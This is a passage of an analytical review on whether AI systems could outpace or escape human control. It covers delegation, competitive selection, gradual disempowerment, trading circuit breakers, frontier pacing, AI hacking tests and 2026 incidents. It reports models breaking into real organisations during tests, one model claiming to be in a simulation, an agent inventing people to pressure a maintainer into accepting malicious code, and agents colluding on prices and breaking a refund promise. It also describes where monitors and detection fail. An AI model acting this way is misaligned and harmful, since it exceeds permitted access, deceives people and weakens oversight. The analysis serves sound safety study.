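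*There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg's 2018 paper on the consequences of fast computing, gives a much older example. An empire cannot hold a province that can rebel and raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. One remedy was to give local governors the power to respond, so the emperor kept the province by delegating decisions about it.

The effect of a slow response depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose a regulator needs 13 weeks to notice a problem and act. If the problem doubles every six months, it is about 1.4 times as large when the regulator acts. If it doubles every week, it is 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as large. But if the regulator has a plan ready and can act within a week, even the faster problem only doubles. Sandberg similarly notes that nothing changes when a controller and the thing it controls speed up equally. He considers preparation most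 useful when there is some time to act but too little for careful thought.

Grace, Young and Hart list several objections. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, and it is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival so far. AI should also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. This last objection is a good one, but if only a machine can respond in time, people can keep up only by delegating the response, and they must decide in advance which dangers the machine should look for.

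### Competition and selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will keep people delegating to AI even if they become worried. In his fictional scenario, companies begin by having AI write emails and other routine material, which people carefully check. After months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save time. They replace detailed instructions with vague goals such as planning a marketing campaign. They then give the AI access to bank accounts, control of other AI systems and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out its plans. Companies and countries that refuse to delegate in this way lose to competitors that do.

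The scenario is believable because each step is fairly reasonable for the company that takes it. But a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 checked decisions in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a company saw such a run, dropped the checks and then let the system make 10,000 decisions a month, it might have up to about 100 errors a month without knowing it. The number could be higher if the work changes or the system behaves differently when unchecked.

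Hendrycks also makes an evolutionary argument. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, companies copy the successful ones, and their generations can be far shorter than human ones. He expects selection to favour selfish systems. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the less scrupulous agent will tend to do better and spread.

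Whether an unscrupulous agent does better than a law-abiding one depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and the fine is $5 million. If the authorities catch one offence in ten, the expected fine is $500,000, and the unscrupulous agent does better. If they catch three in ten, the expected fine is $1.5 million, and the law-abiding agent does better. Selection favours whatever succeeds in a particular environment, and that environment includes enforcement. Selection also need not produce something that dominates the selector, as generations of dog breeding show.

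Hendrycks answers that successful agents would change the environment. They might persuade their overseers that an off-switch makes them less reliable, or become too entangled with essential services to switch off. This danger is real, but selection alone gives little reason to expect a loss of control while people still enforce their rules. It gives much more reason once people have let enforcement lapse in order to compete.

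### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming selfish agents. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Even a government that rigs its elections needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has some reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI can do their work.

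Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies like Patel's automated firms would have money to lobby, the resulting laws would help them automate further, and AI-generated media would influence what voters wanted. At first the disempowerment might be only relative, with people getting richer while their share of influence fell. It would become absolute if people could no longer secure what they needed.

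Oil states provide some evidence. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If so, people may keep their influence after their labour loses its value, but only if they secure it beforehand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people organise, strike and vote, and they can react to a change before it happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Mass unemployment would probably provoke a fierce reaction long before people had lost all their influence. This makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it doesn't settle who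 would win the conflict, since a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, also thinks the outcome is avoidable. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he proposes tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people to organise and learning how to steer civilisation. These steps are all easier while institutions still depend on people.

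### Owning software that is better than you

The main objection to the argument from inferiority is that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and this has not generally disempowered them. The chess engine Leela can beat almost anyone after giving up a rook, but people still run the chess federations. Spreadsheets do arithmetic better than accountants, who use them to get more done.

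The record is less reassuring than it looks, because most of this software does one narrow job towards a goal that somebody else chose, and its users can ignore its output. The record also mainly covers the software's owners. A translation program may empower the company that buys it while leaving a translator without clients. A fairer test would be a field where machines make important decisions about large sums of money, too quickly for anyone to follow. Financial markets have had such machines for about two decades.

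### What fast trading machines won

Automated trading became possible in the 1990s, when exchanges replaced their trading floors with computers that match buyers and sellers. According to Sandberg, delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. *High-frequency trading*, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, soon became a dominant form of trading, and no human could compete with it on speed.

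Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured how much trading firms earn from this speed in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. When news makes a quoted price out of date, several firms race to trade at the old price before whoever quoted it can withdraw it. Ordinary market data show only the winner, so the researchers used London Stock Exchange message records, which also contain the failed attempts.

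| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Races for a typical large company's shares | About one a minute |
| Length of a typical race | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races | About a fifth |
| Share of wins and losses by the top six firms | More than 80% |
| Estimated annual value in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

Speed has therefore made a few firms dominant in the races, but not in the market. Even being a thousand times faster has not let any firm compound a small lead into ownership of the whole market. The races are worth about 0.005% a year of the total value of the world's shares, which is roughly $100 trillion. They cost investors about 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. A faster machine can gain only what out-of-date prices make available, and its rivals spend heavily to reach those prices first.

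Machines took over trading at these speeds, including the moment-to-moment decisions about what to buy, but people kept the profits, ownership of the machines and the right to make the rules.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That arrangement had its most famous test in the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010), a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price.

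High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then sold them rapidly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, which is barely long enough for a person to read a sentence but half a million times as long as a ten-microsecond race. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a penny. After the markets closed, the exchanges and their industry regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

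A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges had adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but these were triggered only by a fall of at least 10%, so they did not halt trading in the flash crash of 2010. Regulators soon added five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Slow institutions therefore regained some control over faster systems, mostly by deciding in advance when trading must stop.

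The crash and recovery took about half an hour, but regulators took nearly five months to explain them. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed, but his case shows that one person with modest equipment could exploit much faster trading programs.

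### What a circuit breaker can miss

Sandberg describes circuit breakers as automated government in a small domain, and warns that they stop only events that somebody foresaw. A good trigger must go off whenever trading needs to stop and at no other time. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter about a war 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped, apparently because trading programs treated it as news. Each trade was normal in size, so a rule about volume would have missed the problem.

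Triggers can also go off too often. On 24 August 2015, the newer American circuit breakers halted trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. The halts probably added to the confusion, since traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading.

Several features of markets made control easier to keep than it might be elsewhere. Every trade on an exchange passes through the exchange's own computers, so its operators can stop all the trading programs at once, and no firm falls behind its competitors by stopping. Operators can also cancel a bad trade, which is impossible with the release of a virus. Trading programs do not try to prevent a halt or argue against one. Earlier prices also give everyone a rough idea of what is normal.

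Stock trading still depends on computers. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for two months in 2020 because of the pandemic, computers handled all the trading, but floor traders could not do the same if the computers stopped. People can pause the computers for as long as they like, at enormous cost, but can no longer do their work. Trading is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people lose control whenever they irrevocably lose a task. It is less reassuring about cases where people also lose the rule-making, because trading computers have never made rules for regulators.

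### How much people had delegated by late 2026

General-purpose AI agents now do work much closer to rule-making, including some of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, estimates how often agents completed tasks without help.

| Research work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
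| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones. Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

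These figures cover tasks, and OpenAI's researchers had delegated far fewer decisions. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to develop or deploy a system, and seldom had agents do high-level planning. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released that month, credited people with every central idea.

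The boundary may already be moving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some of the same researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for long.

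Consumers are delegating decisions too. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. The user can disconnect those accounts, and the loss from a bad purchase is usually small and reversible. Many such agents acting alike could have larger effects, as the trading programs did in 2010.

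### Could people take the work back?

Legislatures often delegate decisions to experts who understand the issues better, such as central bankers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this works because the legislature can monitor the experts, assess their performance and revoke their authority. The same three abilities are a useful check on OpenAI's position.

Monitoring is getting harder because there is so much to monitor. Infobae reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, or about 40 a week, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent a five-day workweek only checking the agents would have about seven and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. AI monitors can help, but the researcher then has to trust them.

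The agents' work is hard to assess because, according to TechRadar, it can look finished but still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. People are unlikely to stop checking agents that fail half the time, but Hendrycks's scenario of lapsing checks becomes more likely as the agents improve.

OpenAI could still revoke the delegation, but its own survey suggests it would have a strong reason not to. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The respondents were enthusiastic users answering hypothetical questions, but their answers suggest that if only one laboratory gave up its agents, it would feel as though it had lost a large part of its workforce while its rivals had lost nothing.

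People in the AI industry disagree about whether they intend to take control back at all. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a roundup of the dispute, the blogger thezvi uses "handoverism" for the plan of letting AI systems take charge. He reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic denies there is a silent consensus for this plan, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to remain in control with the help of AI monitors. thezvi thinks that most AI companies don't want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence. If he is right, a handover could happen without anyone choosing it, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

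### Whether people can slow the machines down

Companies and governments would have more time to work out a plan if they could slow AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic can act faster than a legislature. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

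In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay at least shows that a leading company's managers can still postpone a major training run without being forced to by an accident.

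A 42-day delay may have little effect on what AI can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. That is about 5–7% of the time spent waiting, probably because research continues in the meantime, so the next training run starts later but with better methods.

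Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as law, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that a company can gain more time by restricting how it uses a new AI model than by training it later.

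Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of models separated us from dangerous capabilities, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

A waiting period, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, forces a fast process to pause long enough for slower people to look at it. But an exchange's halt applies to every trader in a share, while Anthropic has bound only itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks a general pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former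 OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

They would also need to agree on a trigger. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

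The two also disagree about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small and says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need China to slow down too.

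## How AI systems have fared against real defenders, rivals and customers

How much time people need depends partly on how well their existing defences work against AI. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents faced security software, human hackers, voters and shoppers, in experiments or by accident. The stakes were far smaller than control of the world, but the other side could often do things a chess opponent can't, such as call for help or switch off a machine.

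### A strong network that nobody was guarding

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. The models had to take administrative control of the part of the network where the fictional company did its research. AISI had not planted a way in, so they had to find one through original security research.

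Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successes, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

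Earlier in 2026, AISI was still testing models on two small networks with no defences. The best model solved one network in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

The Astra models had several advantages an outside attacker would normally lack. AISI had turned off the safeguards OpenAI builds into its public versions. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. Most importantly, the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. But AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets or human guidance, and Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that many companies' networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

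Haigh also said that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Breaking in and avoiding notice are different skills, and they may not improve together. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. The newer model scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%, but its evasion score was almost unchanged, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but Zero Energy called that limit into question within months.

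### When somebody fights back

Tests against active defenders are much rarer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calls for more, because tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders. The paper found that a publicly available coding agent could solve hacking exercises that had defeated most people using 2025 chatbots, taking under an hour on each. None of the targets could respond to the attacks.

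In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender. Across all their networks, the attacker achieved 41–100% of its targets unopposed and 0–55% against the defender.

| Simulated network | Attacker unopposed | Attacker against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks of 6 and 30 machines | Captured every target file | Captured none, against the best defence |
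| Military network | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over about 6, three times as slowly |

The defender did not always have to be as capable as the attacker. As an attacker, a smaller model captured only one target out of 27 on one network and none on the test networks, yet it defended the test networks as well as a leading model did. On the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

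*Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), found that the network mattered more than the defender. In 20 trials where the defender had 30 minutes to prepare, the attacker succeeded in all ten on a company network and none of the ten on a military one, whichever of two models was defending. This supports the incumbents' case in one respect, since people design the networks and can prepare them before an attack. But most organisations have networks more like the company one.

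The military results may overstate how well the defence works. Each trial lasted about six hours, whereas an unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours to take over a similar network. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating old ones well before the trials ended. The attacker was also Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than either Astra. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security products or simulated networks, so an independent repeat of the trials would be useful.

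An AI defender in an experiment can also do things that a company might not allow. In one setup, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defender full control of every machine. A hospital would hesitate to do this because a mistaken response could shut down its own systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who thinks the main obstacles to automated defence are organisational rather than technical. Attackers don't need to worry about breaking things, so Chismon expects defence may struggle to keep up unless organisations work out in advance which automated actions are safe.

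Criminals are already using this difference in speed. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The agents often set off alarms but could finish before anyone organised a response. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole the personal details of about 67,000 people. They also tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this is a count of attempts, so it is unclear how many succeeded.

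A faster attacker can be much more likely to finish an attack, even if it is no better at hiding. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour and can always stop one it notices. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1% chance of finishing. The chance would rise to 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 73% at three hours.

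AI also helps defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers do. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI had several models attack a copy of its own research platform for two weeks. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150, and AISI closed it. A basic commercial alarm system raised no alerts, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity. Finding flaws was cheap, but experienced engineers had to spend a lot of time separating serious ones from false alarms.

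Military exercises have so far provided little evidence about AI attackers. About 1,800 people from 34 countries took part in NATO's biggest cyber-defence exercise in the week before 4 December 2026, but The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) described AI as "oddly peripheral" to it.

### Human hackers as rivals

In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a 72-hour contest in which human teams and AI teams supervised by people attempted the same 36 security challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports results for 958 human teams and 120 AI teams.

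Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although the leading AI teams worked three to four times faster. The AI teams' average advantage was therefore a poor guide to how they would do against the best people, who are likely to be the ones defending a power grid or an AI company. The contest predates the models that solved Zero Energy, so the best humans may no longer be ahead.

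By 2026 many strong hackers were using the agents themselves. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a later contest used agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. This fits Grace's point that an AI system's rivals will usually have AI too, though it doesn't show that the agents caused those teams' high rankings.

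### Systems that broke into real networks during tests

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their models had attacked real organisations while taking security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. In each, a setup mistake left a Claude model connected to the internet, although the test instructions said it was in an offline simulation. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the models lacked the safeguards of the public versions. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Meta and Google each disclosed one case of a model escaping its test environment.

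OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged that the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes how OpenAI's agents also entered Australian government systems in June while looking for statistics.

| AI system | What it gained or did | Who found out |
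|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Entered a security company's database | Anthropic, searching old test records |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | Anthropic, in the same search |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Entered unrelated accounts, then stopped | Anthropic, in the same search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered other organisations' systems | Anthropic, about seven months later |
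| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Reached some internal datasets and login credentials | Hugging Face, within days |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's health statistics service | Reached internal files but no patient records | OpenAI, weeks later |

These systems gained information and access, but there is no sign that any of them acquired lasting control of money, hardware or people, and they do not seem to have been trying to. Anthropic found that its models did not pursue anything beyond the exercise, work with other agents or hide what they had done. The incidents show that current systems can get through the defences of organisations that did not know a test was taking place, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a system tried to keep what it had taken.

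The models' own restraint would not have been reliable protection either. Anthropic's research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept claiming to be in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In a reconstruction of that episode, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

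A lack of money got in the way once. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried and failed to find the money for one. It then found a free service it could use instead. Grace's list of what an AI system lacks at the start is accurate here, but this shortage mattered little because so much of what the system needed online was free.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that an unreliable attacker can still succeed. Fortune (2026) reports that the models took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That is two or three a minute for several days, and the few that worked were enough. A human intruder who failed that often would probably have given up. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and that it found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

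Detection was much slower elsewhere. Australian officials learned of the June break-in when OpenAI told them in September. OpenAI contacted more than 100 organisations, although its agents had not necessarily breached all of them (El Español, *OpenAI revela que sus agentes de IA hackearon una segunda vez*, 2026). The company had complete logs, and no one has reported that the agents tried to hide their activity, yet it was spending $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for unauthorised activity.

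AI monitors may not solve this. Anthropic tested several on its own incidents and found that the newly installed monitors, which block actions as they happen, worked reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

The most deliberate resistance came from a volunteer who maintained a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the institute intentionally allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to the volunteer's project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer, who refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic about three days after the behaviour began and stopped all the runs within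 an hour.

AISI found no resulting harm but thought that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant. A volunteer who reviews code for a well-known project is also more suspicious than most people. The agent's failure shows that social manipulation can fail against someone who is watching for it, but is weak evidence of how often it would work on other people.

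### Changing people's minds

Experiments on political persuasion have much larger samples. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Participants talked with a model about one of 707 political issues, usually for less than ten minutes, and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100.

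The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. In a follow-up of two of the simpler versions, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the most persuasive version's effect faded at the same rate, about six points would remain. Training a model to persuade increased persuasion far more than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims.

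Views of well-known politicians were harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, also from 2025, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That shift is small, but several times the usual estimate of a political advertisement's effect. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points.

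These effects are large enough to matter in a close election. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that AI will not be much better than people at persuasion. However, their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which these studies didn't test. Participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and lost nothing by changing an answer. Someone deciding whether to give a system control of a bank account has much more reason to be careful, and would probably hear from people who disagree.

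### Running a shop

AI agents have themselves been easy to persuade. In early 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model could find suppliers, set prices and talk to customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold some goods for less than it had paid.

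A second attempt with newer models and better tools mostly made a profit, but a similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did not. In December 2025 the newspaper reported that its journalists had persuaded the machine to give away its stock, including a games console, leaving it more than $1,000 in debt. They also used forged documents to fool a second AI agent that was supposed to supervise the first. These customers, who had no special skill, found a weakness by trying things repeatedly, much as researchers did with the Go program KataGo.

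Agents have done better in simulated markets, where the customers are programs. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model in a simulated year of running a vending machine. When it competed against other models, it arranged with them to keep prices high, and it promised a refund that it never paid. The simulation had no competition authority or small-claims court to penalise this behaviour. Hendrycks's argument that competition favours unscrupulous agents fits this market well, but the result doesn't show how the same agent would do where somebody enforces the law.

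Speed can also bring an advantage unrelated to quality. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as making a better offer. A business with slow human staff would do badly in such a market even if it had the better product. But this advantage comes from a flaw in the buyers, which their owners could correct by making them wait for several offers.

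All these business trials used models that are now well out of date, so the losses are poor evidence of what December 2026 models would earn. More importantly, when the shop made a profit, the money belonged to Anthropic or Andon Labs, and they could have closed the shop at any time.

### Mistakes, retries and teams

The best models still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Most errors involved images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

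The fall from about 97% to 86% suggests that many of the errors are sporadic. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always got the rest right, its score would stay at 97% however often it repeated the test. Sporadic errors are bad for a long plan in which every step must work the first time. If each step independently has a 97% chance of success, a 50-step plan has a 22% chance. If the system can detect a failure and retry that step once, the chance rises to about 96%.

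An AI system's unreliability protects people mainly when a failure sets the system back or gets noticed. It hardly mattered at Hugging Face, where the attackers could fail thousands of times before anyone stopped them. It would matter much more to a system that had to deceive a suspicious official, who might report the first mistake. Incumbents can make an unreliable opponent much weaker by limiting its attempts and responding to those that fail.

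Working in teams does not automatically remove such errors. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, also from November 2026, compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams often acted less safely, largely because responsibility was spread among their members. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

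This casts doubt on the common assumption that AI copies will coordinate well, since agents that neglect checks when working for a company might also neglect them when plotting against it. It casts equal doubt on plans to control AI with teams of AI monitors, since each monitor might leave it to another to raise the alarm. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found a simple remedy, which could be used by plotting agents as well as by the people trying to control them.

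*Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, came out in the same month and studied agents that served different users. In four simulated settings where people shared a resource, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. The agents seem to have had difficulty because they represented competing interests, which copies pursuing one goal would not do. The study therefore supports Drexler's view that conflicting objectives make cooperation among AI systems harder, but it is weaker evidence about how well a million copies of one system would work together.

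In a small example from AISI's July test, agents cooperated without being asked to. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The agents had the same task, so their interests did not conflict.

### Solving the Riemann hypothesis without taking over

In Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover, the AI system can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A reader could have taken this as a sign that such a system was a long way off until November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled the question.

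The proof does not mean that a system able to take over the world now exists. The system in the story can both find such a proof and take over, but the first ability doesn't imply the second. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a system can fail any number of times without anyone trying to stop it, a computer can check the final proof, and the work doesn't require a laboratory, an ally or a permit. Taking control from people would require most of these things, and people would try to prevent it.

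An AI system that proved a famous theorem would also gain no power or resources of its own, despite its extraordinary capability. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, but software can't own money, so any prize would go to people. We would expect this from Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob and from Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world.

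But the proof is only weeks old, and nobody has reported that the system behind it tried to gain power, so we can't learn from its behaviour how an attempt would have gone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the system also conceals its aims at first, so a few uneventful weeks would look much the same whether or not they were right.

Mathematical ability could still be a warning sign if it develops alongside more dangerous skills. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, testing them and inventing tools, which is more like research than following a known recipe. Hacking is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and it improved greatly in the same months as mathematics. The evidence for social manipulation is weaker. Chatbots can shift political opinions by several points, but an agent with invented supporters could not get one volunteer to approve its code.

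## Scenario studies, exercises and expert forecasts

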